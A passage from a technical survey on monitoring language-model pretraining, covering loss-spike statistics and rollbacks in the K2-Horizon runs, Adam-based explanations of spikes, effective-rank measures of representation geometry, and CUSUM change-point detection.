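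Using medians keeps an earlier spike from hiding a later one. Suppose a window of 2,100 steps contains ten steps with a loss of 5. The standard deviation would rise from 0.012 to about 0.28, so a later jump of 0.18 would score only 0.6. The median absolute deviation would hardly change, and the same jump would still score about 15.

If losses followed a normal distribution, chance would produce a score above 5 about once in 3.5 million steps. Real losses vary more because some batches contain unusually difficult or damaged text. A loss that jumps for one step and then returns to normal may be due more to the batch than to the weights. Running the same batch through a neighbouring checkpoint would help show which is responsible.

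### Spikes in the K2-Horizon runs

The K2 Team applied this score to the pretraining of all six models, including branches that it later discarded by going back to a checkpoint:

| Model | Steps | Spikes in final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
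| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

For the largest model, 69% of the spikes in the first phase and 35% in the second occurred on discarded branches. Most of its spikes were short, but some were extreme. Half of the spikes in the first phase's final run lasted four steps or fewer. The median peak score was about 17, and the highest was about 950.

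Difficult batches alone can't explain the spikes. The 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same learning rate and weight decay, but their final runs had 225 and 30 spikes respectively. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches and had 403 and 100 spikes, although the 7B model's learning rate was twice as high. Each score is relative to the model's own fluctuation, which may account for part of the difference in counts. The K2 Team has published the training logs, so other researchers could check whether the paired models spiked on the same batches.

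#### The learning rate and late spikes

*K2-V2* reports that the vast majority of spikes in the team's earlier 70B model came in the first 40% of training. That model's learning rate decayed throughout most of pretraining. So did the learning rate of the 0.9B K2-Horizon model, which also spiked mainly early on. The other K2-Horizon models kept their peak learning rate to the end, and only 43–67% of their spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly.

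The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate caused the late spikes. The pattern fits, but the 0.9B model was also the smallest and trained on far fewer tokens than the others. During mid-training, the stage after pretraining, the largest model's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The model had 12 spikes in those 57,000 steps, and ten of them scored below 6. This offers some further support, but the data and sequence length changed too. Training two branches from the same checkpoint, one with a constant rate and one with a decaying rate, would test the explanation directly.

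### A spike that kept coming back

The K2 Team's automatic loss monitor responds to spikes after they happen. Every 30 minutes, it checks the losses from the last 35 minutes. Its restart rule requires ten high losses in a row, as described earlier. A looser rule, which only notifies the engineers, requires five consecutive losses above 0.95 with at least one above 0.99. Half of the first-phase spikes were too short to trigger either rule.

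When the restart rule is met, the monitor resumes training from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. This usually loses at most 250 steps of training, but it can fail repeatedly. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and training resumed from step 199,500. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked within the next few steps.

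Engineers then restarted training from step 196,000, and it passed step 199,538 without a spike. If the data order was unchanged, the batch at that step was not enough to cause the spike by itself, and the state of the weights or the optimizer must also have contributed.

More spikes followed the rollback, near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. Training resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately lets the monitor repeat the same rollback, because repeated failures alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

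These repeats also distort the spike counts, because each recurrence counts as another spike. The repeats came about 95% of the way through the phase, so they lower the share of spikes in the first 40% and make late instability look more widespread than it was.

In smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batch that triggered a brief spike, or restoring an earlier optimizer state, only postponed further spikes. Excluding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but slowed learning. Changing the architecture by adding learned gains to the normalization layers worked better, greatly reducing brief spikes in five pairs of runs with matching seeds. This suggests that the networks without gains were vulnerable to many different batches.

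### Gradient norm as a warning

A large gradient often accompanies a loss spike, so the gradient norm might help predict one. The K2 Team tested this by estimating the probability that a spike would begin at each step, given the gradient norm over the preceding steps. They controlled for the number of recent spikes, the time since the last spike and the time since the last restart.

The gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. Each standard deviation of increase in its logarithm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps before the spike did not measurably improve the prediction. The rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike, so the team doesn't treat it as an independent warning.

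The increase in odds is of limited use because spikes are rare. In the final run of the first phase, one began about every 2,500 steps. A gradient norm three standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds by about 7, but the chance of a spike beginning at the next step would still be only about 1 in 370.

An alarm triggered by gradient clipping would do no better. The program clipped the gradient on 1.5% of first-phase steps, or more than 3,000 times, but there were only 267 spikes, including those on discarded branches. Some of the clipped steps also fell within spikes.

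The slow drift of the gradient norm is no better at predicting loss spikes. In the K2-V2 run, sudden jumps in gradient norm and in loss were both more common in the first half of training, but the underlying level of the gradient norm peaked halfway through the run, after most of the loss spikes. The update norm might be more informative. Marin monitored both norms in its 32-billion-parameter run.

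### How Adam can trigger a spike

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, explain how a spike can arise without an unusual batch. Adam is the optimizer on which AdamW is based. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

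The optimizer then changes the weight by $-\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, apart from small corrections, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ keeps the steps a reasonable size when gradients are large, but this can fail because $v_t$ responds slowly.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time and suddenly rises to 0.1. If $\beta_2$ is 0.999, $\sqrt{v_t}$ is only 0.014 after ten steps at the new value, so dividing the gradient by it gives about 7. If $\beta_2$ is 0.95, $\sqrt{v_t}$ has reached 0.064 and the result is about 1.6. The slower average therefore allows much larger steps while the gradient is growing.

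#### The stability limit

The largest stable step size depends on how sharply the loss curves. For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.5, each step halves the weight's distance from the minimum, but if it is 2.5, each step overshoots and leaves the weight 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Training is therefore stable only while $\eta\lambda$ is below 2.

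Adam divides the learning rate by $\sqrt{v_t}$, and its averaging of gradients raises the limit. The condition becomes

$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{v_t}} < 2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the right-hand side is 38. In experiments with a curvature of 1, Bai and colleagues found that spikes began when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. As training succeeds, gradients and $v_t$ shrink, so this ratio rises towards the limit even though the curvature stays the same.

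In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, training crossed the limit at step 782. The gradient began to grow, but $v_t$ kept shrinking until step 845, which made the instability worse. The loss recovered only once $v_t$ rose. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v_t$ followed the gradient closely and the loss oscillated mildly instead of spiking.

#### Predicting the spike

A network has many directions with different curvatures. A steep direction does no harm while the weights barely move along it. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the current gradient:

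$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\|g\|^2}$$

where $\hat H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss after Adam's rescaling. They predict a spike when $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In a small network trained to fit a curve, the largest curvature in any direction crossed this limit ten times, but there were only seven spikes. All seven occurred when the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit.

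Curvature along the gradient is accurate, but it gives less warning than the largest curvature. In another small network, the largest curvature crossed the limit at step 179, while the curvature along the gradient crossed it only at step 184, when the loss spiked. This measure is therefore more useful for identifying the trigger than for giving a team time to respond.

Random batches make prediction harder still. In a transformer with 10 million weights, the researchers took the lowest value of $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ from the previous, current and next steps. This minimum matched all seven spikes, but it can't forecast the next step because it uses a value from that step. The calculation also takes extra passes through the network, and Bai and colleagues consider it demanding for models much larger than 200 million weights.

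#### A partial remedy

Lower values of $\beta_2$ consistently reduced the number of spikes in a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, K2-Horizon already used a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, and the final run of its largest model still had 154 spikes. Either a short lag can still cause spikes at that scale, or many of these spikes had another cause.

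A falling learning rate may make spikes less frequent, as the K2 Team suspects, but it doesn't necessarily remove their cause. Bai and colleagues proved, for a single weight with constant curvature, that several schedules that gradually lower the learning rate can't keep training stable forever if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1.

The mechanism suggests another signal to log, the ratio of $g_t^2$ to $v_t$ in each layer, which would take little computation because Adam already computes both numbers. Before a spike in the 187-million-weight model, gradients in some layers became very small, which allowed $v_t$ to shrink. The K2 Team tested whether a rise in the gradient norm of the whole network gave a warning, so its analysis could easily have missed a fall in a few layers. The ratio's false-alarm rate in a large run is unknown.

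### Faults that build up slowly

Longer warnings are possible when a fault grows over thousands of steps. Qiu and colleagues' Spectral Alignment check, described earlier, looks for layers whose inputs nearly all fall on the same side of the direction that the weights amplify most. When that happens, the inputs' contributions to the weight update can reinforce each other instead of cancelling. The layer then amplifies that direction more strongly, which can start a runaway process.

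In the small GPT-2 model with the attention fault, the amplification, measured by the largest singular value of the weights, became visibly abnormal only around step 8,000, more than 1,000 steps after the inputs had become one-sided. The gradient norm, measured by the largest singular value of the gradient, would have been misleading because it fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the fault developed. In the team's other failure, caused by a high learning rate, this norm was around 0.01 in both the stable and the failing run.

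Cosine similarity is easier to compare across models than a norm because it always lies between −1 and 1. The average alignment reached about −0.2 early in both failures. By contrast, a largest singular value of 7.5 was normal in the attention experiment, but a value of about 2.5 preceded failure in the other.

The check also takes fairly little compute, because repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose gives a good estimate of the most amplified direction. For a square matrix of size 4,096, each repetition takes roughly 4,000 times less work than a full decomposition. The main weakness is limited evidence. Qiu and colleagues derived the runaway process for a simple network without attention or normalization, and they report no false-alarm rate. Both failures in their experiments were lasting explosions, so the results don't show that the signal would change before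 a four-step spike.

Chen and colleagues describe another slow failure they call a time-bomb spike. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the loss in the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. That run's output logits had been growing faster and faster. In smaller models, failures of this kind were preceded by the growing rounding error in the output layer described earlier.

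### Testing many signals on a toy task

The broadest comparison of warning signals is Karlov and Kravatskiy's experiment on addition modulo 97. They counted a spike when the loss rose at least tenfold above its recent median or stopped being a finite number. A warning counted only if it came in the 500 steps before a spike. When choosing each signal's rule and threshold, they allowed at most two false alarms per 10,000 steps. The results below are from separate test runs, which contained 23 spikes.

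| Signal | Spikes with a warning | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Minimum loss | 23 | 2.34 |
| Minimum gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Maximum log-sum-exp of output logits | 20 | 1.91 |
| Minimum attention entropy | 15 | 1.59 |
| Maximum update norm | 15 | 2.34 |
| Maximum attention logit | 4 | 1.70 |

The minimum loss, the lowest value since the previous check, is a simple signal, but it did as well as any other. Adam's lag could explain this if the alarms went off when the loss and gradients became very small. The networks had learned their training examples almost perfectly, which would make the gradients small and let $v_t$ shrink.

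The false-alarm rates differ because thresholds that met the limit on one set of runs didn't always meet it on the other. Attention entropy raised the fewest false alarms, so the comparison slightly understates how well it did. A separate measure gives the probability that a signal ranks a period just before a spike above an ordinary one, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Attention entropy scored 0.91, close to the minimum gradient norm at 0.92, while the maximum attention logit scored only 0.65. The logit's poor result doesn't contradict its success in the earlier experiments, where attention was often part of the failure.

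This ranking is unlikely to carry over directly to language models. With 30% of the possible sums in the training set, the transformer saw each one about 700 times, whereas a language model sees much of its text once or a few times. A language model's loss also never gets close to zero on ordinary text. A rule triggered by an exceptionally low loss could therefore be useless in pretraining, or mostly detect repetitive documents.

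#### Detecting frozen layers

Karlov and Kravatskiy also used their complexity measure to detect frozen layers from the logged weight norm alone. Their alarm went off when the measure's median over the latest two windows was more than 8.83% below its median over the previous three. They chose this threshold on the small image classifier mentioned earlier. In ResNet-18, a larger classifier, the alarm detected every run in which they froze all layers except the last, but it missed pruning and learning-rate cuts.

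A simpler rule again did better than the complexity measure in the small classifier, where the researchers compared the two. The rule tracked the average absolute change in the weight norm from one step to the next. When the time of the intervention varied, it detected every intervention without a false alarm, while the complexity measure missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs. This makes sense because freezing most of the weights usually makes their norm change more slowly.

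A language-model team could use the same idea to look for layers that have accidentally stopped updating, though logging each layer's update norm would be more direct. Thresholds set on one network need checking on another, even a similar one. A detector fitted to one network trained on handwritten digits detected only 26 of 87 interventions when applied to others, and raised false alarms in 10 of 58 comparison runs.

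### Do spikes do lasting damage?

A warning is worth acting on only if the spike would do more harm than the response. The before-and-after comparison in *BioMatrix* is the most direct evidence that many spikes are harmless. Both models recovered within a few steps without intervention. *BioMatrix* attributes the spikes to occasional batches with large gradients, which is plausible for a varied mixture of text and biological sequences but was not tested. An average held-out loss could miss damage to a rare skill.

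In the K2-V2 run, by contrast, some wide spikes hurt performance on benchmarks, so the K2 Team rolled training back after wide spikes but let it continue after narrow ones. The report gives no figures for the damage. The two accounts are compatible, since a loss that stays high for hundreds of steps gives the optimizer far more time to move the weights in a bad direction.

K2-Horizon's largest model performed well despite the 154 spikes in its final run, but there is no matching run without spikes, so we can't tell whether they harmed it. We can't tell from the discarded branches either if they stop soon after the spike. The branch whose loss climbed to 5.4, for example, ended 433 steps after the trouble began. A proper test would continue both the spiked branch and its replacement for the same number of tokens, then compare them on held-out text and benchmarks.

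Unnecessary rollbacks waste compute. The deepest rollback in the 7B run went back 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training. Bai and colleagues identify neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic spikes in their transformer experiments but consider telling them apart an open problem.

A loss curve without spikes doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint is healthy either. During the 3.7B model's mid-training, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K scores fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint, with no spike in the loss, and recovered by the next. The cause is unknown, but the model may have changed the form of its answers rather than lost ability. GSM8K scores were also unstable during K2-V2's mid-training, partly because the model changed its output format and the scoring program could no longer read some of its answers.

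## Does the geometry of hidden representations mark stages of training?

A network's hidden vectors can change greatly while its loss curve stays smooth. The vectors for thousands of tokens form a cloud of points, and several groups have used the cloud's changing shape to divide training into stages. Their results conflict. One group found that the cloud contracts, expands and contracts again, while another found that it collapses early and never recovers.

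### Measuring the shape of the cloud

Take $n$ hidden vectors $h_i$ with average $\mu$. Their covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top$$

The eigenvalues of the representations' covariance matrix, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, are the variances along independent directions, and together they form the covariance spectrum. The effective rank, which researchers often call RankMe, is an entropy-based measure calculated from each eigenvalue's share of the total, $p_i$. Four directions with shares of 0.25 each have an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18.

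The participation ratio answers the same question with squares instead of logarithms:

$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is 4 and 1.06 for the same two sets of shares. Squaring makes small shares count for very little, so this measure depends more on the strongest directions.

A third measure, alpha-ReQ, describes how quickly the spectrum falls off. It is the exponent $\alpha$ of a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, fitted to the spectrum. If $\alpha$ is 1, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and if $\alpha$ is 2, it has a quarter. With four directions, these values correspond to effective ranks of 3.46 and 2.43. When variance concentrates in fewer directions, $\alpha$ rises and the effective rank falls.

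A shared mean can dominate anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which comes entirely from the shared part. Subtracting the mean, called centring, brings the average to about zero. If the individual parts spread evenly over 100 directions, centring also raises the effective rank from about 2.2 to 100.

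A single outlier feature can be just as misleading. Suppose each of a hidden vector's 6,144 entries is 1 or −1 at random, except for one that is always 100. The average cosine similarity between vectors rises from 0 to 0.62, and centring removes the effect. But if the outlier switches randomly between 100 and −100, centring doesn't remove its effect. The effective rank drops from 6,144 to about 54 and the participation ratio from 6,144 to 2.6, although the other 6,143 entries vary exactly as before.

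### Three phases under a falling loss

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and kept only the last layer's vector for the last token, a vector that can draw on the whole text.

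The loss and gradient norm fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed direction twice. It dropped quickly while the learning rate warmed up. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B still produced repetitive text that ignored its context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. It fell again in the compression-seeking phase, as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and with different texts, sample sizes and sequence lengths. OLMo-2 7B later went through further expansion and compression, so a fall in effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that a run has entered its last phase.

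To connect the phases to behaviour, the team compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data, then predicts whatever usually followed it there. On TriviaQA, which contains factual questions, this stretch was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases, so agreement with the lookup model mostly reflects short-range memorization. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose abruptly at about the time agreement peaked, and most of the gain came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, which contains multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout both phases.

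Across the checkpoints of six models, SciQ accuracy had a correlation of −0.62 to −0.89 with effective rank and 0.54 to 0.84 with $\alpha$. However, accuracy also improved while the effective rank was rising, so the negative correlation can't hold within every phase. Its strength depends partly on how many checkpoints come from the compression phase. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, which makes the very small p-values misleading. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

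They also tested which directions the models need. Keeping only the ten strongest directions cut SciQ accuracy to 16–23%, no better than guessing among four options. Removing those ten directions changed accuracy by about one percentage point. The team concludes that one has to measure the whole spectrum. The result complicates the idea that compression consolidates useful knowledge in the strongest directions, because growth in a few directions that SciQ hardly uses could lower the effective rank without affecting the information needed to answer the questions.

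The best evidence for what causes the phases comes from a small linear classifier. It went through all three phases when some classes were more common than others and it had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vectors. The small model separated the common classes first, then expanded. When it began to separate the rare classes, it had no spare directions left, so it reused the strongest ones. With equally common classes, or with enough dimensions, the effective rank kept rising instead of falling at the end. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error also removed the compression. These controls make the explanation plausible, but the small model lacks the attention and nonlinear layers of a language model.

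### Effective rank and the training recipe

A high effective rank could be a by-product of good training settings. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training 108 small models with 4 to 75 million weights, not counting embeddings. They varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and number of training tokens.

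They used the output matrix rather than the hidden vectors, and calculated the shares from singular values instead of their squares. Singular values of 10 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.36 by this method, but 1.06 if the values are squared first, so results from the two methods are not directly comparable.

Models with a lower loss tended to have a higher effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million weights and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but they improved the loss only up to a certain batch size and then made it worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, even in the smallest models, which performed best with weak decay.

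The team then revisited a known problem in small Pythia models, whose loss rises late in training. Earlier researchers had blamed the low rank of the output matrix. In Pythia-14M, the effective rank did drop sharply as the loss rose. A matching OLMo-style model, which arranged its attention and feed-forward blocks differently, showed neither change. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the OLMo-style model on fewer tokens with small batches, its effective rank gradually fell to a low level, but the loss still didn't rise. A low rank alone is evidently not enough to cause the failure. A sudden drop might still be a useful warning, though Pythia-14M is only one example.

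Across all the models, the effective rank of last-token hidden vectors correlated positively with loss, at 0.77. A linear correction for model size and token count reduced the correlation to −0.01, a correction based on a scaling law left it at 0.73, and controlling for all the training settings gave −0.12. The relationship therefore depends heavily on which correction is used. Adding effective rank to a predictor of loss that already included model size, compute and token count explained less than 1% more of the variation.

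These results are a good reason not to rank finished models by effective rank. They don't rule out the phases, because a measure can be useless for comparing models and still track changes within one run. The effective rank of hidden vectors also varied much less between training recipes than the effective rank of the output matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the two measures as interchangeable. They also summarize the earlier study backwards, linking memorization to low rank and generalization to high rank.

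### When dimension estimates disagree

Effective rank measures how variance is spread over straight directions, which can differ greatly from the number of directions in which neighbouring points vary. Points along a curve that winds through 100 dimensions may have a high effective rank, even though neighbouring points differ only in their position along the curve. A cloud that is extremely long in one direction and thin in 20 others has an effective rank close to 1, but nearby points may differ in all 21 directions.

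TwoNN estimates this local dimension by comparing each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In two dimensions, the second is typically about 1.41 times as far away, but in ten dimensions only about 1.07 times. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, applied TwoNN and several other estimates to the same checkpoints. They first re-expressed the activations as combinations of 600 learned patterns, so their numbers aren't comparable with those of the three-phase study. For Pythia-410M, the estimates changed as follows between steps 10,000–22,000 and 126,000–138,000:

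| Estimate | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 142 to 128 | 261 to 204 | 4.4 to 2.2 |
| TwoNN | 52 to 45 | 76 to 68 | 16 to 12 |
| Graph-based dimension | 19 to 19 | 37 to 24 | 6 to 5 |
| Directions needed for 70% of variance | 88 to 96 | over 100 throughout | 1 to 1 |

In the first layer, the effective rank fell while the number of directions needed for 70% of the variance rose, so even the direction of change depends on the estimate. In the last layer, a single direction held at least 70% of the variance, which is consistent with the effective rank being below the TwoNN dimension. Someone who logged only the last layer's effective rank might conclude that the model had almost collapsed, although the middle layer's effective rank was still above 200.

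A single score also doesn't show which directions hold the variance. In an example from Bernas and colleagues, four directions have variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.001, which give a participation ratio of 1.22. Removing the two strongest, which are responsible for most of the original concentration, lowers the ratio to 1.002. The remaining variance is more concentrated because the third direction has 1,000 times the variance of the fourth.

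Their main experiment suggests how a few directions may come to dominate. Across ten models, they compared the gradient's strength along the strongest activation directions with its strength along the same number of other directions. Early in training, the gradient was often at least ten times as strong along the strongest directions, and the difference usually shrank later. Training may therefore reinforce directions that are already strong, at least early on. The strongest directions can grow this way without the network acquiring a new ability.

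### A collapse without recovery

In *NITP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitored the effective rank during training instead of measuring it afterwards from checkpoints. At regular intervals they took the last layer's vectors for all valid tokens in a mini-batch, centred them and calculated the effective rank. With ordinary next-token prediction, the effective rank collapsed rapidly and steadily, then stayed low. The average cosine similarity between random token pairs rose throughout training.

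The researchers interpret this as degeneration. The loss leaves much of a hidden vector unconstrained as long as the next token gets a high probability. They therefore added a second task, in which the last layer had to predict an early layer's vector for the next token. This kept the effective rank higher, and the average score of a mixture-of-experts model with 9 billion weights rose from 40.3 to 42.9 across 13 benchmarks.

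The extra task also gives the network more information to learn from, so the improvement doesn't show that the low rank was harmful. In a model with 3 billion weights, the researchers penalized similarity between tokens' vectors directly instead of adding the extra task. Pushing the vectors apart evidently wasn't enough to improve performance, since the average score on five benchmarks was 20.8, compared with 21.1 for ordinary training and 23.6 for the extra task.

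Four details of the measurements might explain why this team saw no recovery.

| Study | Vectors | Text | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last layer, last token of each text, centred | Fixed sample | Fell, rose, fell again |
| Zhang and colleagues | Last layer, all tokens, centred | Current mini-batch | Fell and stayed low |

Both teams used the last layer and centred the vectors, so neither choice easily explains the conflict. A lack of centring might explain part of the rise in cosine similarity, because Zhang and colleagues say they normalized the vectors for that measure but don't mention subtracting the mean.

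The choice of tokens is a more likely explanation. A sample of all tokens includes the first token of each sequence, which often has massive activations. Suppose ordinary vectors have a variance of 1 in each of 1,280 directions, and one token in 8,192 has an extra value of 10,000 in one entry. That token lowers the effective rank from 1,280 to about 2.7. A sample of only the last tokens of long texts would exclude these first tokens. The size of the effect also depends on whether the program takes the vectors before or after the final normalization, which limits such values.

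The models differ too. Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of English, Chinese, code and mathematics, and held the learning rate constant for most of the run. The OLMo-2 and Pythia runs used other data and lowered the rate gradually. We can't separate the effect of the models from that of the token choice using the published results. Calculating both versions of the effective rank on the same Pythia checkpoints would separate them without new training.

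### Tracking geometry during a run

The number of vectors limits the effective rank. After centring, $n$ vectors can vary in at most $n-1$ directions, so 1,000 vectors can never give an effective rank of 2,000. Estimates are also too low well before they reach this limit. If a cloud spreads evenly over $d$ dimensions, the participation ratio measured from $n$ independent vectors is approximately

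$$\frac{d}{1+d/n}$$

For 6,144 dimensions, this gives about 860 with 1,000 vectors and 3,800 with 10,000. If a program measures every token in the current batch, the cloud could therefore appear to expand just because the batch size increased. Li and colleagues needed about 10,000 samples. Ten thousand tokens from two long documents would be a poor substitute for tokens from 10,000 separate texts.

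Fixed text is better than fresh samples for detecting phases, because a new data mixture would change the samples even if the network stayed the same. A set of 15,000 texts of up to 512 tokens contains at most 7.7 million tokens, about a quarter of one training batch for the largest K2-Horizon model. The program needs no gradients, so a measurement would take less than a tenth of the computation of one training step, plus the time to analyse the covariance matrix. Measuring once every 1,000 steps would add very little computation, but it could miss a change lasting 200 steps.

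The participation ratio takes less computation than the full spectrum because it doesn't require the eigenvalues. It equals the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. A team could log it more often and calculate the full spectrum only occasionally.

The log should cover an early, a middle and a late layer, and include the length of the mean vector and the share of variance in the strongest direction. These numbers help distinguish a shared drift or a growing outlier from a broader change. It also helps to repeat the calculation without first tokens and other tokens with unusually long vectors, as Song, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*.

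### Testing whether a phase is structural

Song and colleagues found an abrupt change early in the training of Pythia-1.4B. They paired the participation ratio of a document's tokens with a measure of how far the document's average vector lies from those of other documents. In eight finished models from five architecture families, the two measures settled in a similar range as text passed through the layers. At step 256, almost none of the measurements from Pythia-1.4B's later layers fell in this range, but by step 512 the vast majority did.

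Most of the measurements at step 0 also fell in this range, although the network had learned nothing. To distinguish trained from untrained networks, the team examined how the measurements changed from layer to layer. In untrained networks, a change in one layer tended to continue in the next, whereas in trained networks the size of one change had almost no influence on the next. Pythia-1.4B at step 0 behaved like an untrained network. The shape of the cloud at one checkpoint is therefore not enough to identify that checkpoint's stage of training.

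An abrupt change in geometry doesn't by itself show what the network learned. If a geometric phase reflects a new mechanism, its timing should match a change in behaviour across runs, not just within one. Suppose the effective rank starts falling at step 20,000 with one random seed and at step 35,000 with another. If the phase is related to TriviaQA accuracy, accuracy should also start rising about 15,000 steps later in the second run than in the first. Comparing changes between successive checkpoints would also help, because two measures that drift steadily can correlate even if they are unrelated.

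The initial contraction coincides with the learning-rate warmup, so the schedule's effect needs a separate test. If a longer warmup delays the contraction by the same amount, the contraction is probably a response to the learning rate. It could still reflect a real change in the network, but it wouldn't be an independent sign of progress.

Intervening on the geometry would be more convincing. A team could start two branches from the same checkpoint near the peak in effective rank and use a penalty to keep the rank high in one. If long-range question answering improved only in the branch without the penalty, compression would probably be necessary for that improvement. If both branches improved equally, compression would be a side effect. The penalty could also slow learning, so the team would need a control branch with a penalty of similar strength that leaves the effective rank free to fall.

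Effective rank is also a delayed signal for monitoring, because a peak becomes visible only after the rank has started to fall, and random variation makes the delay longer. In the Pythia models, TriviaQA accuracy began to rise rapidly at about the same time as compression began, so testing the model on a few hundred questions might reveal the change just as early.

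## How can thousands of noisy signals be watched for changes?

A team that logs one number for every layer, expert and attention head soon has thousands of curves, too many to inspect by eye. Change-point detection looks for points where a series shifts in level, spread or slope. Online methods use only past values, so they can raise an alarm during a run. Offline methods divide a complete series into segments and can date a change more accurately because they use data from both sides of it, but their results usually come too late to help the run.

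### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the best-known online method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), as a way to monitor factory output. It adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. To detect a rise, it computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its normal level. The slack $k$ is subtracted every time, so ordinary noise keeps pulling the sum back to zero. An alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects falls.

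Suppose a held-out loss normally averages 2.000 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the team uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$:

| Reading | Loss | $z_t$ | $z_t - k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.003 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.011 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.991 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.002 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.014 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.009 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2.021 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
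| 8 | 2.018 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The alarm goes off at reading 8. The sum was last zero at reading 4, so the best estimate is that the change began at reading 5. No single reading was more than 2.1 standard deviations from normal, so a three-sigma rule would have missed this shift.

### False alarms against delay

The average run length is the expected number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change, when it measures the detection delay. The software company SAS publishes these values for a one-sided CUSUM with independent, normally distributed readings:

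| $k$ | $h$ | No change | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
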